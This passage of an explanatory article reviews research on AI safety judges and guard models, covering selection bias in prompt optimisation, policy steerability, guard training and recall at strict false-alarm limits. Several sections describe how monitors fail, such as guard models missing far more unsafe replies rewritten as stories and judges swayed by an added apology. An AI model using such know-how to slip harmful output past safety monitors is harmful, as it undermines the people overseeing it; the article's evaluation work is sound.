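|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSPy, before optimisation | 82.9% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 8 |
| DSPy, with optimised examples | 93.2% | 86.4% | 100% | 6 |
| DSPy, majority vote of several answers, no optimisation | 90.0% | 89.2% | 92.6% | 2 |

The 10-point gain was measured on only 50 test prompts. The published percentages imply that the judge made seven errors before optimisation and three afterwards. The filter also blocked a different number of prompts each time, so the versions didn't answer the same items. Lemos and colleagues note that the filter blocked some of the real jailbreaks, which helped recall. A majority vote without optimisation came close to the optimised result.

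The paper also compares these versions with a handwritten prompt, but the figures reported for that prompt can't all be right. The table lists 100% recall, 72.4% precision and 59% accuracy, whereas that recall and precision would imply an accuracy of about 83%.

The optimiser in this experiment was set to maximise recall, which is risky because a judge that flags everything has perfect recall. Lemos and colleagues saw this problem in a related task, detecting faulty code written by a language model. GPT-4o mini started with 100% recall and 64% accuracy. Choosing examples for recall raised accuracy to 70%, while choosing them for correct labels raised it to 82%. For a safety judge, it would be more sensible to maximise recall at a fixed false-alarm rate.

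The largest gain came from the weakest starting prompt. On the same code task, MIPROv2 rewrote a very simple instruction, and accuracy rose from 37.3% to 74.0%. The data were about half faulty and half correct, so the original prompt was less accurate than random guessing. A large improvement may therefore be due more to a weak original prompt than to the optimiser.

### Why the best of twelve prompts looks better than it is

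Choosing the prompt with the highest score introduces a bias, even when everyone is honest and the labels are perfect. Suppose a team tries 12 prompts on 300 labelled items, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 85%. The standard error of each measured score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{300}} \approx 0.021$$

or 2.1 points. Some prompts will score above 85% by luck and others below it. The highest of 12 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 3.4 points too high. The team will report 88.4% for a prompt that is no better than the other eleven.

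The next table gives the expected exaggeration, in points, for other numbers of prompts and items, still assuming that all the prompts are 85% accurate and make independent errors.

| Prompts tried | 100 items | 300 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of prompts and shrinks with more labels. This is somewhat reassuring for users of automatic optimisers, which can easily try 50 prompts.

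Real prompts tend to fail on the same difficult items, which reduces the bias. A sample with many hard items lowers every prompt's score without favoring any one prompt. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two prompts' errors, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.5, the bias falls from 3.4 points to 2.4, and with 0.75 it falls to 1.7.

Choosing the best prompt is still worthwhile when the prompts really differ. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points around 85%, and the errors are again independent. The winner of 12 prompts will appear about 5.9 points better than average, of which about 4.0 points are real and 1.9 are luck. Testing the winner on fresh items removes the bias, but with 300 items the result still has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way.

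Small development sets make the problem much worse. The DSPy optimiser in the jailbreak experiment chose among sets of examples by their recall on 60 development prompts, only 30 of which were jailbreaks. If it compared ten sets that each had a true recall of 85%, the best-scoring set's measured recall would be about 9 points too high on average. The score on separate test prompts therefore matters, and 50 test prompts are too few.

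Biskupski and Kleber's score of 0.96 is mildly biased in the same way. It is the highest of 36 scores on the full datasets, which apparently include the roughly 240 items from the first test. Scores were slightly lower overall on the full datasets, as one would expect after a selection, though the added items may have been harder. GPT-4o came first with all three prompts, so its lead is probably real even if 0.96 is a little high.

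### A change of style in the replies

A fresh test set guards against choosing a prompt that scored well by luck, but it usually comes from the same source as the development set. Replies in live traffic may be written differently. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested how much style alone affects the verdicts of four guard models. They took 100 replies, half of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite each one three ways, as a bulleted list, in the tone of a news report and as a story. New human labels for the rewritten replies agreed almost perfectly with the old ones, so the rewriting had not made unsafe replies safe.

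| Guard model | Missed, original | Missed, list | Missed, news | Missed, story | False alarms, original → story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12% → 18% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 unsafe replies on the stories instead of 6, a rise of 0.24 in its miss rate. WildGuard missed only five more. The three models that missed more also raised fewer false alarms, so part of the change is a general shift towards "safe" that a lower threshold might correct. That shift can't fully explain the results for the HarmBench classifier or ShieldGemma, whose accuracy fell by 8 and 7 points, compared with only 2 for WildGuard.

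Llama Guard 3, by contrast, became slightly stricter. A benchmark could therefore get quite different safety results for a model that often writes in a storytelling style, depending on which of these judges it used. Eiras and colleagues ran this test only on trained guard models, so it's unclear whether a prompted judge would do better. A prompt can tell the judge to ignore style, but that might not work.

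### An apology in front of the same reply

Specific surface features can sway a judge too. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 prompted models choose the safer of two replies or declare a tie. In one test, the replies were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right answer was a tie.

GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the version with the apology, by a net margin of 97 points out of 100, and GPT-4o preferred it by 83. Command R Plus almost always correctly judged the two versions tied, while the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points. Fake citations mostly counted against a reply, and longer phrasing with the same meaning had either a small effect or a negative one.

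These margins exaggerate the practical effect, since even a slight preference can break a tie. In a more realistic test, the researchers compared replies from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's replies. That model's share of wins rose by at most 15 points. Swapping the order of the two replies changed the result by as much as 29 points. Order doesn't matter when a judge labels one reply at a time, and the other figures can't be assumed to hold for that task.

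Judges that matched the human labels more often were not consistently more robust, and neither were larger models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain how a judge can agree with human labels without being robust. If 80% of the safe replies in a labelled set contain an apology, a judge can score well by looking for apologies, and testing it on held-out samples from the same set won't reveal this. Using a panel of several judges reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

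The worked example about robbery in Biskupski and Kleber's prompt addresses a similar problem, since it shows a reply that sounds disapproving but is still harmful. Scoring the same labelled replies with and without such an example in the prompt would be an easy way to check whether it makes a judge less sensitive to apologies.

### Replies obtained under attack

Researchers often use judges to count how many attacks on a model succeed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests this use by comparing the verdicts of four trained judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models. On a balanced sample of 2,746 replies, the judges' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

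The judges' low accuracy is partly a result of how the researchers built the sample, so it doesn't mean that they are right only half the time on all such replies. People labeled only replies that another trained judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This removed most of the refusals, which are easy to judge. Any judge that agreed completely with StrongREJECT would flag every remaining reply and score exactly 50% on a balanced sample, however well it did on the replies that were left out.

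The human labels show many false alarms. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful, or about 22%. The text reverses the percentages, but the chart of ratings and the size of the balanced sample fit the counts. The labels were generous in one respect, since a reply that tried to comply counted as harmful even if its information was wrong. Because of false alarms, an attack can appear to succeed by producing odd text that a judge flags, and attacks that generate many replies give the judge more chances to make that mistake.

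Changing the threshold wouldn't help much. One judge, JailJudge, had a ROC-AUC between 0.48 and 0.64 on replies from Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the attack, so its scores barely separated harmful replies from harmless ones in this sample. Agreement among judges couldn't replace human labels either, because on some requests the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. When three of the judges were wrong about a reply, the fourth usually was too.

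The researchers suggest multiplying an attack's measured success rate by the judge's precision on human-labelled replies. If a judge flags 60% of attempts as successful, but only half of those flags are correct, the corrected rate is 30%. The correction requires labels for each combination of attack and model, because precision varies between them, and it still leaves out the harmful replies that the judge missed.

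They also offer a benchmark of 41 requests that are easier to judge, on which the judges' average accuracy rises from under 60% to 70%. These are the requests on which the same judges had scored highest, so some of the gain again comes from selection, this time of requests rather than prompts.

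## Judges given a changed safety policy

The main appeal of zero-shot use is that a judge can apply a new policy as soon as someone writes it, while a fine-tuned judge may need new labels and another training run. This only works if the judge follows the new text. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges changed policies and found that most largely continued to apply their previous standard of harm.

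### Understanding the request and applying the policy

Alloula and colleagues, at Oxford and the AI company Cohere, split a judge's task into two steps. The judge has to understand the request, which means working out what category of content it touches on and how severe it is. It then has to apply the policy to that understanding. If $h$ is the understanding step and $g$ is the policy step, the verdict on request $x$ under policy $s$ is

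$$f(x \mid s) = g(h(x), s)$$

Suppose a user asks the imaginary cooking assistant, "Which wine goes with mushroom risotto?" An app for adults might treat mentions of alcohol as unsafe only when they encourage dangerous drinking, while a primary school's app might treat any mention of alcohol as unsafe. The correct verdict is then "safe" for the adults' app and "unsafe" for the school's. A judge that answers "safe" both times has failed to apply the school's policy, even if it understands the request.

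If the user writes "alky", the paper's example of a made-up word for alcohol, instead of "wine", a judge that doesn't know the word may misunderstand the request and so miss the violation of the school's policy. A line in the prompt that explains the word should fix this.

The study measures sensitivity, the share of verdicts that change when the researchers add an explanation of an unfamiliar term, and steerability, the share that change when they change the policy. Both measures count changes in either direction, so a judge that changed its answers at random would look sensitive and steerable. The researchers therefore also report accuracy.

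Ten of the judges were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. The other three were guard models: Llama Guard 4, Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI trained to apply whatever policy a developer writes.

The judges were able to use new facts supplied to them. Explanations of slang or events from after July 2024 raised F1 by an average of 0.06 on 194 English requests that contained them. Explanations gave no consistent benefit on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because most of the models had already learned the regional terms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. In one failure, no judge changed its verdict on a request containing "learn Chinese" when given the explanation that sports fans say this to a bad player who may end up in a Chinese league, perhaps because the phrase also makes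 sense literally.

### Small changes to a familiar policy

The original policy covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. Neutral information about most of these is safe. The researchers changed this policy in two ways:

- The mixed variant makes any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe.
- The strict variant makes any mention of the five categories unsafe, including a question about where to find resources on self-harm.

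Removing the policy altogether changed average accuracy by no more than about 2 points on any dataset, because the original policy is so close to what the models learned in training. The same is probably true of the policies in most safety benchmarks, so a high score on one doesn't show that a judge follows the policy it was given.

On the multilingual requests, the variants should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. The table shows the judges' average balanced accuracy against the correct labels under each policy.

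| Items judged | Original policy | Mixed variant | Strict variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual requests | 67.2% | 57.5% | 54.1% |
| Replies to them | 72.6% | 68.9% | 68.4% |
| Requests with new terms | 66.4% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| Replies to them | 65.7% | 66.8% | 62.1% |

The paper's title is broader than its results support. The large drops in accuracy are all on the multilingual requests, where judges given the strict variant were barely more accurate than if they had always given the same answer. In the other rows, accuracy fell by at most about 4 points, and in one it rose slightly. On SORRY-Bench, a public set of replies to unsafe requests, one changed policy raised accuracy by 2 points and another lowered it by 5.

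A small drop in accuracy doesn't mean that the judges followed the new policy. If a change affects 15 of 100 requests, a judge that ignores it loses at most 15 percentage points of accuracy. Counting changed verdicts avoids this problem, but a judge that wrongly flagged neutral questions about self-harm under the original policy can keep those verdicts and be right under the strict variant. The fairest measure would be accuracy on only the items whose correct label changed.

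### When judges do follow an unusual policy

Alloula and colleagues think safety training gave the models an idea of harm that a prompt can't easily override. To test this, they removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort requests into "category 1" and "category 2" under the same rules. On the multilingual requests, the judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the variants. Accuracy under the mixed variant rose from 57.5% to 68.1%.

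Neutral labels raised accuracy in eight of the ten combinations of changed policy and test items. In one of the other two, the strict variant on multilingual replies, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, so the extra changes weren't always correct. The neutral prompt was also simpler. It directly specified which content belonged in which category, while the safety prompt required the judge to rate severity and then convert that rating into a verdict. Some of the gain may therefore come from clearer instructions.

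In another test, the policy classed any mention of a ball sport as unsafe and everything else as safe. Most judges scored above 95% on 240 replies about sports and other harmless topics. Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron did much worse, which fits the idea that guard models are particularly likely to keep applying the policy they were trained on.

The researchers then applied the sports policy to the multilingual requests. Many of these requests were harmful, but none mentioned sport, so the correct verdict was always "safe". This policy contradicts safety training far more than the mixed variant does. Most judges still got nearly every verdict right, but the Claude models, Nemotron and the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya were wrong on more than 15% of the requests.

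Most of these judges can follow a policy that contradicts their training, at least when it looks nothing like an ordinary safety policy. They do worse on a familiar policy with a few unusual rules, perhaps because they apply the version they were trained on. Unfortunately, most companies' policies are of this kind. The school's policy, for example, would probably look ordinary apart from its rule about alcohol.

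Some judges were consistently easier to steer than others. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability had no significant correlation with accuracy under the original policy, so a team can't use an ordinary benchmark to find a judge that will follow its rules.

### Training a model to read any policy

Developers can also train a guard model to apply whatever policy is in its prompt. Inan and colleagues did this to a limited extent with Llama Guard by deleting policy categories at random during training. Later developers wrote thousands of policies for training.

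Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, describe a guard model for company rules from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One. They built its training data in four stages:

1. People wrote about 500 rules, and language models helped expand these to 5,000. Examples include "Do not give discounts" and "Do not discuss religion".
2. A program combined the rules into 40,000 policies. A typical policy had three or four rules, but some had dozens.
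3. Language models wrote conversations between fictional customers and a company's assistant. In some, the customer tries to talk the assistant into breaking a rule.
4. GPT-4o checked each conversation against one rule at a time. A conversation violates the policy if it breaks any rule.

DynaGuard receives the whole policy at once, so its training partly teaches a small model to do in one pass what a prompted GPT-4o did in several. Human annotators agreed with 92.6% of the labels in a sample of 743 harder examples. An operator could also run a prompted judge on one rule at a time, though the cost would rise with the number of rules.

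In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to check records of what an AI agent did, such as sending a document to someone. They focused on changing only the policy, so one training example has a policy that permits the action and another has the same record with a policy that forbids it. Other examples keep the policy and change the record, for instance by having the agent refuse. They also changed the order and labels of the rules, much as Llama Guard's developers had shuffled its category numbers.

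*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes Roblox Guard, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the gaming platform Roblox trained on 384,233 examples from a greater variety of sources. About 210,000 of these came from three public datasets, which kept their own categories and definitions. Language models generated the rest from Roblox's policy, which has 25 categories and restricts many things that a general safety policy allows, such as directing users to another platform.

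Nandwana and colleagues also varied the format of the instructions, for example by changing whether the label, the category or the reasoning came first. To test whether this helped, they trained another version with one fixed template. Its F1 was lower on nine of 13 benchmarks, higher on three and equal on one, with an average loss of 0.8 points. The largest loss was on XSTest, where F1 fell from 86.4 to 83.4. On Roblox's own benchmark, the fixed-template version scored 80.7, compared with 79.6 for the version trained on varied templates. Varied templates may help a little, but differences this small could also come from chance variation between training runs.

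Removing the generated examples had a much larger effect, lowering F1 on Roblox's benchmark from 79.6 to 20.3, although the judge still received the policy in its prompt. So training on three other policies had not taught this model to apply a fourth. GPT-4o scored 66.3 without training on Roblox's examples. Nandwana and colleagues don't report a score for the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, so we don't know whether training on the public datasets made the model better or worse at applying Roblox's policy.

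### Comparisons with untuned models

Hoover and colleagues tested DynaGuard on DynaBench, a set of 543 conversations with rules that were not in the training data. The 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 73.1, compared with 70.1 for GPT-4o mini and 60.7 for Qwen3-8B, the model it was fine-tuned from. Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1, even though the researchers had put the rules in its prompt as a custom category.

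They also trained Qwen3-4B on different kinds of data and measured F1 on DynaBench and on WildGuard's ordinary safety test.

| Training data for Qwen3-4B | WildGuard test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Ordinary safety data | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Conversations with company rules | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |

Ordinary safety training added nearly 39 points on the safety test but less than 7 on DynaBench. A model can therefore become much better at recognising common harms without learning to follow arbitrary rules. The conversations with company rules improved both scores. (The untuned score of 26.7 is surprisingly far below the 60.7 of the 8-billion-parameter model, so some of the gain may come from formatting or from a difference in how the researchers ran the two models.)

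Feng and colleagues ran several of these judges on DynaBench and on their own test of agent records, where half of the 1,000 examples violate the policy. The table shows the judges' accuracy.

| Judge | Feng and colleagues' test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' model, 4 billion parameters | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion, trained on fixed categories | 59.0% | 51.6% |
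| GPT-5.2, untuned | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, untuned | 72.1% | 80.9% |

Both policy-reading guard models did well on their own developers' test but scored 16 to 18 points lower on the other test. The untuned models scored more consistently across the two tests and beat both guard models on DynaBench. The guard models' training on one kind of policy therefore didn't fully carry over to another kind.

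GPT-5.2's main weakness on the agent records was false alarms. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 42% of the records that complied with the policy, compared with 4% for the trained model. Gemini's accuracy would be about 80% if its 103 unreadable answers didn't count as errors.

### AdaGuard and an untuned Gemma

Capital One has a different guard model that is also called AdaGuard. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained it from a Gemma 4 model with 4 billion parameters. It receives a list of policies and gives a verdict on each. They trained it to write out its reasoning only for the policies it classifies as difficult. They compared it with other judges on 12,291 examples, with an average of 6.6 policies each. An example counts as a violation if it violates any of its policies.

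| Judge | Trained as a guard model? | F1 | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | no | 88.8 | 3.9 |
| AdaGuard, 4 billion, reasoning when needed | yes | 88.2 | 7.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion, low reasoning effort | yes | 86.7 | 8.1 |
| AdaGuard, 4 billion, no reasoning | yes | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | no | 85.9 | 17.1 |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion, no reasoning | yes | 79.6 | 2.3 |
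| WildGuard, 7 billion | yes, on fixed categories | 77.5 | 1.4 |

The untuned Gemma scored 0.6 points higher than AdaGuard and took about half as long because it wrote far fewer tokens. AdaGuard needs much less memory, but these results give a company that can run the larger model little reason to train a small one.

OpenAI's training also made little difference on this test, where gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.8 points higher than gpt-oss, the model OpenAI built it from. It gained more on the ordinary safety benchmarks, averaging 91.2 compared with 87.7 for gpt-oss. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-safeguard took 63 seconds per example and its F1 on the changing policies fell to 77.7.

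Training helps small models more, especially weak ones. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues scored every policy separately, training raised the small Gemma's F1 from 74.8 to 80.1. The same training raised Nemotron Nano, another 4-billion-parameter model, from 26.8 to 64.5, still well below the untuned Gemma.

The top results in the table warrant caution. The test came from the same synthetic pipeline as AdaGuard's training data, and a larger Gemma 4 model wrote at least some of the reasoning and verdicts behind the labels, which may favour both Gemma and AdaGuard. The researchers kept the test's categories out of training, but they took one from each of 20 families of harm, so the training data could still include closely related categories.

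WildGuard, which was trained on fixed categories, scored an F1 of 77.5 on Capital One's test but only 20.9 on DynaBench. The two papers may calculate F1 differently, but a gap this large suggests that a judge can do fairly well on Capital One's test by applying ordinary ideas of harm and making little use of the policies. The near tie between AdaGuard and the untuned Gemma is therefore weak evidence of how either would handle the school's rule about wine.

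### How far a written policy can replace training

Putting the policy in the prompt can replace most of the training for a large, capable model when the policy describes familiar harms in new words or covers a completely separate subject. Small models generally need training, and even then they may only learn to apply policies similar to those they were trained on. Changing a few rules in a familiar policy is riskier because a judge may keep applying the old rules while its overall accuracy looks fine.

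An operator can check for this with a small set of requests, some of which should get a different label under the changed rule. The school could collect 50 harmless requests that mention wine or beer and 50 that don't, and run all of them under both the adults' policy and its own. A judge that follows the policy should change its verdict on all of the first 50 and none of the others. If it changes only 17, roughly the rate in Alloula and colleagues' multilingual test, the school could state the rule more directly, check it in a separate call or try neutral labels. If none of these works, the school can use the 100 requests to test a different judge or one it trains itself.

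## Judges held to a low false-alarm rate

The school's 100 requests can show whether a judge follows a rule about wine, but in heavy traffic even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a service receives one million requests a day, and 1% of them are harmful. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% flags 9,900 of the 990,000 harmless requests, and a judge with a rate of 0.1% flags 990. An operator who can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms has to raise the judge's threshold until the number falls within that limit. The important measure is then how many harmful requests the judge still catches.

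In October 2025, Chegini and colleagues compared judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict with the same judges answering directly. Reasoning usually raised accuracy, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it lowered the average recall of all nine judges they tested on safety. Reasoning also changed whether the zero-shot or the fine-tuned judge did better.

### Nine judges, each with and without reasoning

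Eight of the judges were general-purpose models used zero-shot. Five were ordinary Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and three were models trained to reason at length before answering (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a version of DeepSeek-R1). The ninth was Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on the *GuardReasoner* training data, about 127,000 examples with written reasoning. The researchers tested all nine on requests from ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation set, Aegis and WildGuard, and on replies from HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest and WildGuard.

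In both modes, the score came from the probabilities at the verdict token. The researchers stopped the three reasoning models from reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block at the start of the answer. For the ordinary models they used two different prompts, which makes the comparison slightly unequal because only the reasoning prompt hinted at a policy. It included sample reasons, such as that a request seeks instructions for illegal or harmful activities.

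The researchers also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, average recall without reasoning was 10.0% using the stated numbers and 30.6% using token probabilities. With reasoning, it was 15.5% and 16.8%. With the stated numbers and no reasoning, recall was zero on five of the nine test sets. Stated confidence comes in coarse steps, so if 3% of the safe items and most of the harmful ones all get a 95, any threshold that flags those harmful items will exceed the 1% limit.

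### Zero-shot and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B

The table compares the same model before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy is measured at the default threshold of 0.5. The other rows give recall after the threshold is raised to meet the false-alarm limit. All figures are averages over the nine test sets, weighted by size.

| Measure | Zero-shot, reasoning | Fine-tuned, reasoning | Zero-shot, direct | Fine-tuned, direct |
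|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.7% | 80.6% | 80.0% | 76.9% |
| Recall at 5% false alarms | 55.1% | 46.0% | 57.4% | 62.6% |
| Recall at 3% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 49.3% | 54.8% |
| Recall at 1% | 29.5% | 13.8% | 31.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at 0.1% | not reported | 3.7% | not reported | 19.8% |

When the false-alarm rate is limited to 1%, the judge with the lowest accuracy performs best of the four, and the fine-tuned judge with reasoning, which has the highest accuracy, performs worst.

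With reasoning, the order reverses somewhere between 5% and about 15%. At its default threshold, the fine-tuned judge had an average false-alarm rate of 15.3% and caught 76.9% of the harmful items. The zero-shot judge caught 74.3% at a rate of 15%, so fine-tuning was about level or slightly ahead there, and 9 points behind at 5%. (This is only a rough comparison, because the fine-tuned judge's false-alarm rate ranged from 7% to 44% across the test sets.)

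Without reasoning, fine-tuning helped at every strict limit that the paper reports for both judges, including on sources outside the training data. With false alarms limited to 5%, the fine-tuned judge caught 75% of the harmful requests in OpenAI's set and 53% in HarmBench, while the zero-shot judge caught 65% and 42%. Yet their ROC-AUC is almost the same, at 0.884 and 0.882. A 6-point lead over the first 5% of the false-alarm axis adds only 0.003 to ROC-AUC, so the metric barely reflects performance in the range that matters most to a strict operator.

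Here is what the fine-tuned judge would do with the million requests, if its rates on the test sets held for live traffic.

| Fine-tuned judge | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, default threshold | 15.3% | 7,690 | 151,470 | 5% |
| Reasoning | 1% | 1,380 | 9,900 | 12% |
| Reasoning | 0.1% | 370 | 990 | 27% |
| Direct | 1% | 4,000 | 9,900 | 29% |
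| Direct | 0.1% | 1,980 | 990 | 67% |

Even the best of these settings isn't very good. At a limit of 0.1%, the direct judge misses four harmful requests in five.

### Why reasoning can raise accuracy and lower recall

Chegini and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned judge's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many of the wrong ones. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7. In one example from ToxicChat, the estimated probability that a safe request was unsafe rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% at the end.

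*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), which studies model judges more generally, independently supports the first part of this. It finds that scores are often more sharply concentrated after reasoning, and that removing the reasoning often improves performance.

Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate depends only on the order of the items, so pushing scores towards 0 or 1 doesn't lower it if the order stays the same. Recall falls when safe items are among the highest scores. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe requests, and at the default threshold both flag 800 of the harmful ones and 150 of the safe ones. Both have an F1 of 0.82. The first judge scores 600 of the harmful requests above all its false alarms. The second gives its false alarms scores as high as its correct flags, so the two are evenly mixed. At a 1% false-alarm rate, which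 allows ten false alarms, the first judge catches at least 600 harmful requests and the second catches about 53.

The fine-tuned judge with reasoning behaved like the second one on XSTest. At the default threshold, it caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, or 76 of what must be 78, with a false-alarm rate of 17.9%. When the false-alarm rate was limited to 5%, it caught two, and at 1% it caught none. More than 5% of the safe replies must therefore have scored at least as high as nearly all the harmful ones. Some of these scores may have been exact ties, since extreme probabilities can round to the same value, but the paper doesn't report how many. Without reasoning, the same judge caught 78% of the harmful replies at the 1% limit.

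The evidence that reasoning causes the confident errors is weaker than it looks. The researchers tracked the probability of "Unsafe" during the reasoning and found that it rose steadily on average, but they averaged only over false alarms. An item counts as a false alarm only if its probability ends above 50%, so the average would probably rise somewhat even if reasoning changed the probabilities at random. The recall figures are better evidence because they cover all the items.

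Reasoning raised accuracy on the safety tests for seven of the nine judges, but by more than 1 point for only four. It lowered accuracy for the zero-shot Llama 3 8B and for DeepSeek-R1. Without reasoning, Llama flagged 1,095 safe items. Reasoning corrected 705 of these and added 63 new false alarms, which the researchers present as an example of how reasoning improves accuracy. But Llama's overall accuracy fell by 2.3 points, so if the counts cover the same items, reasoning must have made it more lenient, adding more missed harmful items than the net 642 false alarms it removed.

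On the safety tests, ROC-AUC was higher without reasoning for seven of the nine judges. The paper states that reasoning generally improves ROC-AUC, but that is true only of its other task, checking whether an answer is supported by a source text. So where reasoning raised accuracy on safety, it probably did so by moving scores to the correct side of 0.5, since the ranking usually didn't improve. On OpenAI's moderation set, reasoning raised the fine-tuned judge's accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4%, while its ROC-AUC fell from 0.950 to 0.921. A better threshold would presumably have achieved much of that gain in accuracy without reasoning.

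Reasoning sometimes improves recall even at strict limits. With false alarms limited to 1%, K2-Think caught 41% of the harmful requests in Aegis with reasoning and 28% without. Reasoning also raised QwQ-32B's recall from 27% to 71% on one set of medical questions in the source-checking task. Its false-alarm rate with reasoning was only 2.4% there even at the default threshold, so there were few confident errors to reduce its recall at the strict limit.

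### Training the same model with and without reasoning

Chegini and colleagues describe a single fine-tuning run, on examples that all included reasoning. The fine-tuned direct judge is the same model made to skip the reasoning at test time, so it was not trained to answer directly. That may explain some of its low accuracy and its uncertain scores. A fairer comparison would train a second copy on verdicts alone.

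In June, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared two ways of training a smaller Llama model, with 1.2 billion parameters, on the same GuardReasoner data. One version learned to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other learned to write only the verdict. In the Fiddler experiment, the reasoning came after the verdict. Na trained each version three times, using the same optimiser and number of passes through the data for both.

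| Model | F1 with reasoning | F1 with verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1.2 billion parameters | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5, 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| LeanGuard, 395 million | not applicable | 82.90 |
| GuardReasoner, 1 billion, as released | 82.05 | not applicable |

The reasoning made no difference to F1 for Llama. It lowered F1 considerably for T5, an older model, though Na gives this result less weight because small models of that kind have trouble generating long text. LeanGuard, an encoder with a classification head, slightly outscored the released reasoning judge with roughly a hundredth of the compute. Biskupski and Kleber found a small gain from putting the explanation first, but in prompted judges, so their result doesn't conflict with these.

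Na argues that the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict that the model has already reached. When he had a trained judge write its reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed for only 5% of inputs. This doesn't show that the reasoning has no effect, since useful reasoning would also tend to reach the same answer each time. He also estimated the verdict from the model's internal state at several points in the reasoning, and the average confidence stayed at about 0.67. This seems to conflict with the steady rise that Chegini and colleagues found, but they averaged only over false alarms. An average over all inputs could stay flat while some scores rise and others fall.

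The equal F1 scores don't show which version of Llama an operator should use under a strict limit on false alarms. F1 depends on the verdicts at one threshold. The two imaginary judges above had the same F1, but at a 1% false-alarm rate one caught about eleven times as many harmful requests as the other. Also, a third of the average measures how well the judge recognises refusals, which is a different task.

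Na reports recall at a 1% false-alarm rate only for the encoder, LeanGuard, and a reasoning judge. LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful items and the reasoning judge 10.1%, although F1 scores for the two kinds of judge are less than a point apart. Chegini and colleagues would predict a gap in this direction. But the two models differ in architecture and pretraining as well as in reasoning, so reasoning may account for only part of the gap. Recall at the same false-alarm rate for the two Llama versions would isolate the effect of reasoning, but Na doesn't report it.

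His claim that the encoder is also more robust to bad labels has a similar gap. LeanGuard's F1 fell only from 83.0 to 80.6 when he randomly made 30% of its training labels wrong, but he didn't train a reasoning judge on the same bad labels. Random errors are also the less harmful kind, as Khan and Misri found with Laya.

Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that take several steps to apply. Capital One's AdaGuard may be an example, since its F1 on changing policies rose by 1.6 points when it could reason about the difficult ones. Nobody has reported its recall at a strict false-alarm limit.

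### Setting the threshold before comparing judges

Chegini and colleagues tried two ways to keep reasoning without losing so much recall. One was to tell the judge to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% at a 1% false-alarm limit, though direct answers still did better overall. The other was to average the judge's scores with and without reasoning, which requires running it twice. In the zero-shot safety tests, the average had the best recall at the 1% limit for three of the five ordinary models, by at most about 1 point, but lost 3 points for the largest Qwen model.

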